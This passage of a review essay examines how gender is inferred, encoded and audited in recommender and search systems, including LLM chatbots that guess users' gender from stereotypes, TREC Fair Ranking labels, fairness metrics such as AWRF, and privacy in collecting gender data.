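
The reviewed papers appeared before chatbots became a common source of recommendations. A chatbot can infer a user's gender even if nobody designed it to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested this with conversations in which users mentioned things stereotypically associated with a particular group. The researchers examined the models' internal states, partly with simple classifiers trained to detect information about the user. They also asked the models questions whose answers might depend on who the user was.

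When users had not described themselves, all the models tested inferred their identities from stereotypical cues, especially their gender and race. For some groups, the models kept doing this even after a user had stated a different identity at the start of the conversation. The model then has the self-identification that Pinney and colleagues prefer, but partly overrides it with a guess.

Models can also give gender more weight than a person's own interests. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) asked versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma to recommend university programmes to users with different stated genders. The models steered men towards engineering, and women and transgender users towards social policy. Women and transgender users still received many social-policy suggestions when the request emphasized a strong engineering background. This comes close to directly testing the claim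 that individual information should outweigh group assumptions, and here the assumptions made the advice worse.

New users fare no better. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 little more than details such as age, gender or language, and found gendered stereotypes in their suggestions of music, films and colleges. They measured bias rather than whether people would have liked the suggestions, so their results can't show whether using gender made the suggestions more accurate. Both models are fairly small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the leading chatbots of late 2026 may behave differently.

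The objections to stereotyping and to unrequested guesses therefore apply to chatbots with little change. The feedback argument is less certain to apply, because a model can learn stereotypes from its training text before it makes any recommendations.

The advice is harder to follow for a chatbot. The designers of a film service can decide not to build a gender predictor, but a chatbot's developers have no separate predictor to leave out. Telling the model to be fair is not a reliable substitute. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) found that such instructions sometimes made models over-adjust their recommendations in response to a gender they had inferred from pronouns. Developers can still audit a model for this problem by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in their gender cues and comparing the answers. Because they write the cues themselves, they don't need to collect or guess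 any real person's gender.

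## How should gender be recorded and measured when it is needed?

Pinney and colleagues make four recommendations for researchers who have a good reason to use gender. Researchers should use an inclusive concept of gender, with methods that can handle more than two groups. They should document how they obtained every label. They should recruit non-binary participants when gender may matter to the results. When they build new datasets, they should collect gender data respectfully, preferably by asking people.

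### A method with room for only two groups

The first recommendation applies to statistical methods as well as data, and Pinney and colleagues use Ekstrand's own research to show why. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (Ekstrand and Kluver, 2019), a preprint of a 2021 journal article, examined whether book recommenders favour authors of one gender. It combined public records of what people had read or rated on Amazon, GoodReads and BookCrossing with author records from the Virtual International Authority File (VIAF), which pools data from libraries around the world.

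Women wrote 22.7% of the Library of Congress books for which Ekstrand and Kluver could find the author's gender. Readers were closer to parity, since books by women accounted for 48.2% of the times that GoodReads users rated or shelved a book whose author's gender was known. Recommenders that learned from which books people had chosen, rather than from their star ratings, mostly reproduced each reader's own balance, so people who read more books by women were recommended more books by women. Ekstrand and Kluver also tried forcing the lists to contain equal numbers of men and women. The better of their two simple methods reduced accuracy by less than 8% in 18 of 20 tests.

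No non-binary authors appear in these results. VIAF lists authors only as male, female or unknown, although the cataloguing format behind it allows any term. Ekstrand and Kluver acknowledged this problem, but their statistical model would have excluded non-binary authors even if VIAF had recorded them. For each reader, the model used the number of books with a known author gender, *n*, and the number of those by women, *y*, to estimate the probability *θ* that such a book would be by a woman. It used the binomial distribution, *y* ~ Binomial(*n*, *θ*), which allows only two outcomes for each book.

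Suppose a reader has five books by women, four by men and one by a non-binary author. A researcher using a binomial model must either drop the tenth book, which makes the share of women five out of nine, or count it with the men's. A multinomial model has a separate probability for each group, so it would record 50%, 40% and 10%. With VIAF's data, both models would give the same answer, but Pinney and colleagues still recommend methods like the multinomial model because researchers can then update the analysis if better data appear.

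### From 26 labels to three

Pinney and colleagues found few examples of inclusive data. Their main one comes from the Fair Ranking track at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organized by the US standards agency, NIST. Two of them, Raj and Ekstrand, helped to organize the track. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, explain that teams had to find Wikipedia articles for volunteer editors to improve. To score well, a team had to both return relevant articles and divide the editors' attention fairly among world regions and, in biographies, among genders.

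The organizers of the TREC Fair Ranking Track took people's genders from Wikidata, the database that supplies facts to Wikipedia. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 labels. The organizers merged "transgender female" and "cisgender female" into "female", and did the same for men. They put the remaining labels into one category, which they called "third" in 2021 and "non-binary" in 2022.

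| Category in 2022 | Pages | Labels it absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 1,495,647 | Includes 197 "transgender male" |
| Female | 353,933 | Includes 636 "transgender female" |
| Non-binary | 571 | "Non-binary", "genderfluid", "intersex", "hijra" and others |
| Unknown | 4,610,461 | Pages with no gender listed, mostly not biographies |

Using fewer gender labels made the scoring more practical. In 2022 the track combined gender with seven other characteristics, such as region and occupation, which produced about 11 million possible combinations. Using all 26 gender labels plus "unknown" would have produced about 75 million, nearly all of them empty.

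Pinney and colleagues acknowledge that merging transgender women and men into the female and male categories may hide discrimination against them. Those two labels occur 833 times, more than the 615 labels that went into the non-binary category. Transgender women make up only 0.2% of the female category, so a search engine could rank all their biographies at the bottom of its results and barely change women's share of attention.

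The non-binary category is also a mixture, since its 615 labels include 94 for "intersex" and 70 for "eunuch", which usually describe people's bodies rather than their gender identities. Wikidata stores them all in one field for "sex or gender". Ekstrand and colleagues classify their data as "binary+other", using the scheme from "Much Ado About Gender". That paper did not count "other" as an inclusive category, so the 2021 version, at least, does not meet its standard. The data still let an auditor see a group that a binary encoding would leave out.

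### An audit that misses a whole group

Adding a third gender category doesn't guarantee that an audit will detect when a system excludes the people in that category. Suppose an auditor decides that women and men should each get 48% of listeners' attention on a music service, and non-binary musicians 4%. The auditor then tests two rankings.

| | Women | Men | Non-binary | Gap between women and men | Total variation distance |
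|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 48% | 48% | 4% | 0 points | 0 |
| Ranking A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 points | 0.04 |
| Ranking B | 52% | 44% | 4% | 8 points | 0.04 |

If the auditor compares only women with men, ranking A looks perfect, even though it includes no non-binary musicians. Total variation distance covers all three groups. It is half the sum of the differences between the actual and target shares, ignoring their signs. For ranking A this is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.04, and for ranking B it is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.04. The measure therefore gives the complete exclusion of one group the same score as a moderate tilt from men towards women.

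TREC used a different measure for single rankings, called attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). It gives more weight to articles near the top of a list: 1 for each of the first two places, 1/2 for the fourth and 1/4 for the sixteenth. Adding up these weights for each group gives the group's share of attention. AWRF then compares the actual shares, *p*, with the target shares, *q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

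JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*), where *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2

The final score is 1 minus this divergence, so a perfectly fair ranking scores 1. Ranking A scores 0.980 and ranking B scores 0.999. AWRF correctly scores A lower, and A's divergence is about 17 times B's. But an auditor who saw only the 0.980 could easily conclude that A was nearly perfect.

Excluding a small group completely lowers the score by only about half of the group's target share, and in TREC's data that share was tiny. The organizers set the target by averaging the mix of genders among relevant articles with an ideal mix, because they wanted neither to copy Wikipedia's existing imbalance nor to ignore real differences in relevance. They describe the ideal as equality, but their 2021 code set it at 49.5% women, 49.5% men and 1% for the third category. Only 452 of about 1.8 million pages with a known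 gender belonged to that category. For a topic with the same mix as Wikipedia as a whole, the third category's target would be about 0.5%, and a system that excluded it would lose about 0.0025 points on gender. By comparison, the two highest fairness scores that year, which also covered geography, differed by 0.010.

The simplest remedy is to report each group's share divided by its target, alongside any overall score. Non-binary musicians score 0 in ranking A, while no group scores below 0.92 in ranking B. The auditor also needs enough data to rule out chance. If each place in a list had a 4% chance of going to a non-binary musician, 44% of 20-song lists would include none. Over 200 places, the chance of finding none is about 0.03%.

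*Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2022) compared AWRF with other measures of fair ranking, using book recommendations and searches for scholarly articles. The measures often gave different results about which systems were fairer, but the paper recommended AWRF for single rankings, partly because it works with more than two groups and can count one person as belonging partly to several. Researchers still use it with the TREC data, as in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026).

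AWRF can use various formulas to compare actual and target shares, and the choice can matter a great deal, as rankings A and B show. An earlier preprint, *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020), said it could not yet recommend one. Its gender data came from the book study, so it did not test how the measures treat a small non-binary group. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) comes closer to this problem, finding that several other measures can give nearly perfect scores to rankings that put a minority at a disadvantage. It tested only two groups but says most of the findings should apply to more.

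### What to write down, and whom to recruit

The second recommendation is the easiest to follow. Pinney and colleagues want researchers to state where each gender label came from, which options people had, and whether the label describes gender identity or expression. If nobody asked the person their gender, researchers should explain how they chose the label. If they got the data from another organization, they should also find out where that organization got it.

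A dataset might list the invented singer Robin Hale only as "female". A useful note would add that a commercial supplier provided the label, that the supplier's staff chose it based on photographs, and that they could enter only "male", "female" or "unknown". Another researcher would then know that the label records perceived expression and that the supplier had no way to enter Robin's identity.

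Ekstrand and Kluver document the data in their book study well, although they use binary gender categories. They report how many books they lost at each step, such as when a book had no listed author or an author had no VIAF record. In the GoodReads data, they found a male or female label for only about 35% of books. They warn that they do not know whether the missing authors are more often of one gender. Otherwise, a reader might assume that the near parity on GoodReads applied to all the books there.

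The third recommendation is to recruit non-binary people explicitly for studies in which gender could be a key variable, because ordinary recruitment will often miss them. If one in 100 potential participants is non-binary, a study of 30 people has a 74% chance of including none. Adding a non-binary option to the questionnaire would not help in such a study, because no participant would choose it.

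A study with three non-binary participants can reveal problems that the researchers had not considered, such as a form that a participant can't complete truthfully. This may be why Pinney and colleagues stress the recommendation for small qualitative studies, in which researchers closely interview or observe people. Three participants are too few to estimate how non-binary people in general respond to a search engine. A researcher who wants to compare group averages needs many more, and should say so if the study has too few.

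### Asking people, and protecting their answers

The preference for self-identification rests on people's right to define their own gender. Pinney and colleagues refer readers to the HCI Gender Guidelines, written by researchers in human-computer interaction, for how to word survey questions. Two of those researchers, Spiel and Haimson, had proposed a question with Lottridge in 2019. It asks for a person's gender and offers "woman", "man", "non-binary", "prefer not to disclose" and "prefer to self-describe", the last with a space to write in. People can choose more than one answer.

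Researchers must still decide how to analyse the answers. Someone may choose both "woman" and "non-binary", which AWRF can handle by counting the person partly in each group. Written answers may produce as many labels as Wikidata has, so researchers will usually have to combine some categories, but they can keep the original answers and explain what they combined.

Researchers can't ask people to identify their own gender if those people are dead or can't be reached. Pinney and colleagues accept expert annotation in such cases if it respects people's right to identify themselves or to stay out of the data. They cite 2016 rules from the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, a group of libraries that share catalogue records. Under these rules, a cataloguer could rely on an author's explicit statement or the pronouns in the author's own biography, but not on a name or photograph.

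Those rules were out of date when "Much Ado About Gender" appeared in 2023. In 2022 a later task group from the same programme advised cataloguers to stop recording gender in authors' records, and to delete existing gender entries when they edited a record for another reason. Pinney and colleagues do not mention this change. The change weakens their use of library cataloguing as a model for expert annotation, although it fits their warning that collecting demographic data can itself be dangerous.

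It also affects their advice to choose methods that can use better data later. In 2019 Ekstrand and Kluver hoped that new Library of Congress records would help researchers include non-binary authors. If libraries follow the 2022 advice, their records will gradually contain less information about gender, and outside auditors will find it harder to check whether recommenders treat women or non-binary authors fairly.

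More detailed gender records can be more accurate but also more dangerous. The library format, for example, can store several genders for one author, with a start and end date for each. This lets a cataloguer correct an old label without erasing it, but it also makes public that the author transitioned, and roughly when. Even without dates, anyone who compares two editions of a dataset could notice that a person's gender had changed.

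To calculate an audit's totals, someone must first link gender to individual people. A music service could invite its artists to state their gender voluntarily, explain that it will use their answers only for audits, and store the answers separately from their public profiles. It would also have to be careful with small groups, because a published table showing that the service's only non-binary jazz musician had 12 listeners may identify that person. Hiding every group with fewer than ten people protects their privacy but may remove non-binary artists from the audit again.

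The 2022 cataloguing advice concerns records that anyone can read, so it does not rule out such a confidential survey. The case against recording gender is strongest for public, permanent records of named people who never agreed to it, and much weaker for voluntary answers that only an audit team can see. However, if audits rely on those answers, outsiders can audit a service only if it gives them access.

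### Should researchers record sex instead?

Pinney and colleagues focus on gender and say little about when researchers should record sex. Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, addressed this in a review for the UK government, published in March 2025. She recommended that public bodies and researchers collect data on biological sex by default, and said they should ask about gender identity in a separate question if they need it. She argued that sex matters in areas such as health and crime, and that questions combining sex with gender identity produce unreliable data on sex.

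In search and recommendation research, the better choice depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. Anatomy may be the relevant factor in searches for clinical trials. In an audit of musicians or authors, the likely cause of unequal treatment is how listeners, publishers and critics see them, and those people usually assume someone's sex at birth rather than know it. Sullivan's default would also be impractical for TREC, whose organizers could not have questioned the subjects of 1.8 million biographies.

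Asking about both sex and gender identity would let an auditor check whether a service treats transgender women worse than other women, which TREC's encoding does not allow. Pinney and colleagues describe survey questions from the Williams Institute, a research centre on sexual orientation and gender identity, that ask separately about transgender status, though they report criticism that this approach is too reductive. The drawback is privacy, because a record of both sex and gender identity shows who is transgender. An audit team might justify collecting such data for a specific test of discrimination, but collecting it by default for every music or shopping account is hard to justify.

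Sullivan and "Much Ado About Gender" disagree, but a field like Wikidata's "sex or gender" conflicts with both Sullivan's advice and the paper's documentation rules. When the value is "female", an auditor can't tell whether an editor meant the person's sex, their gender identity or both.
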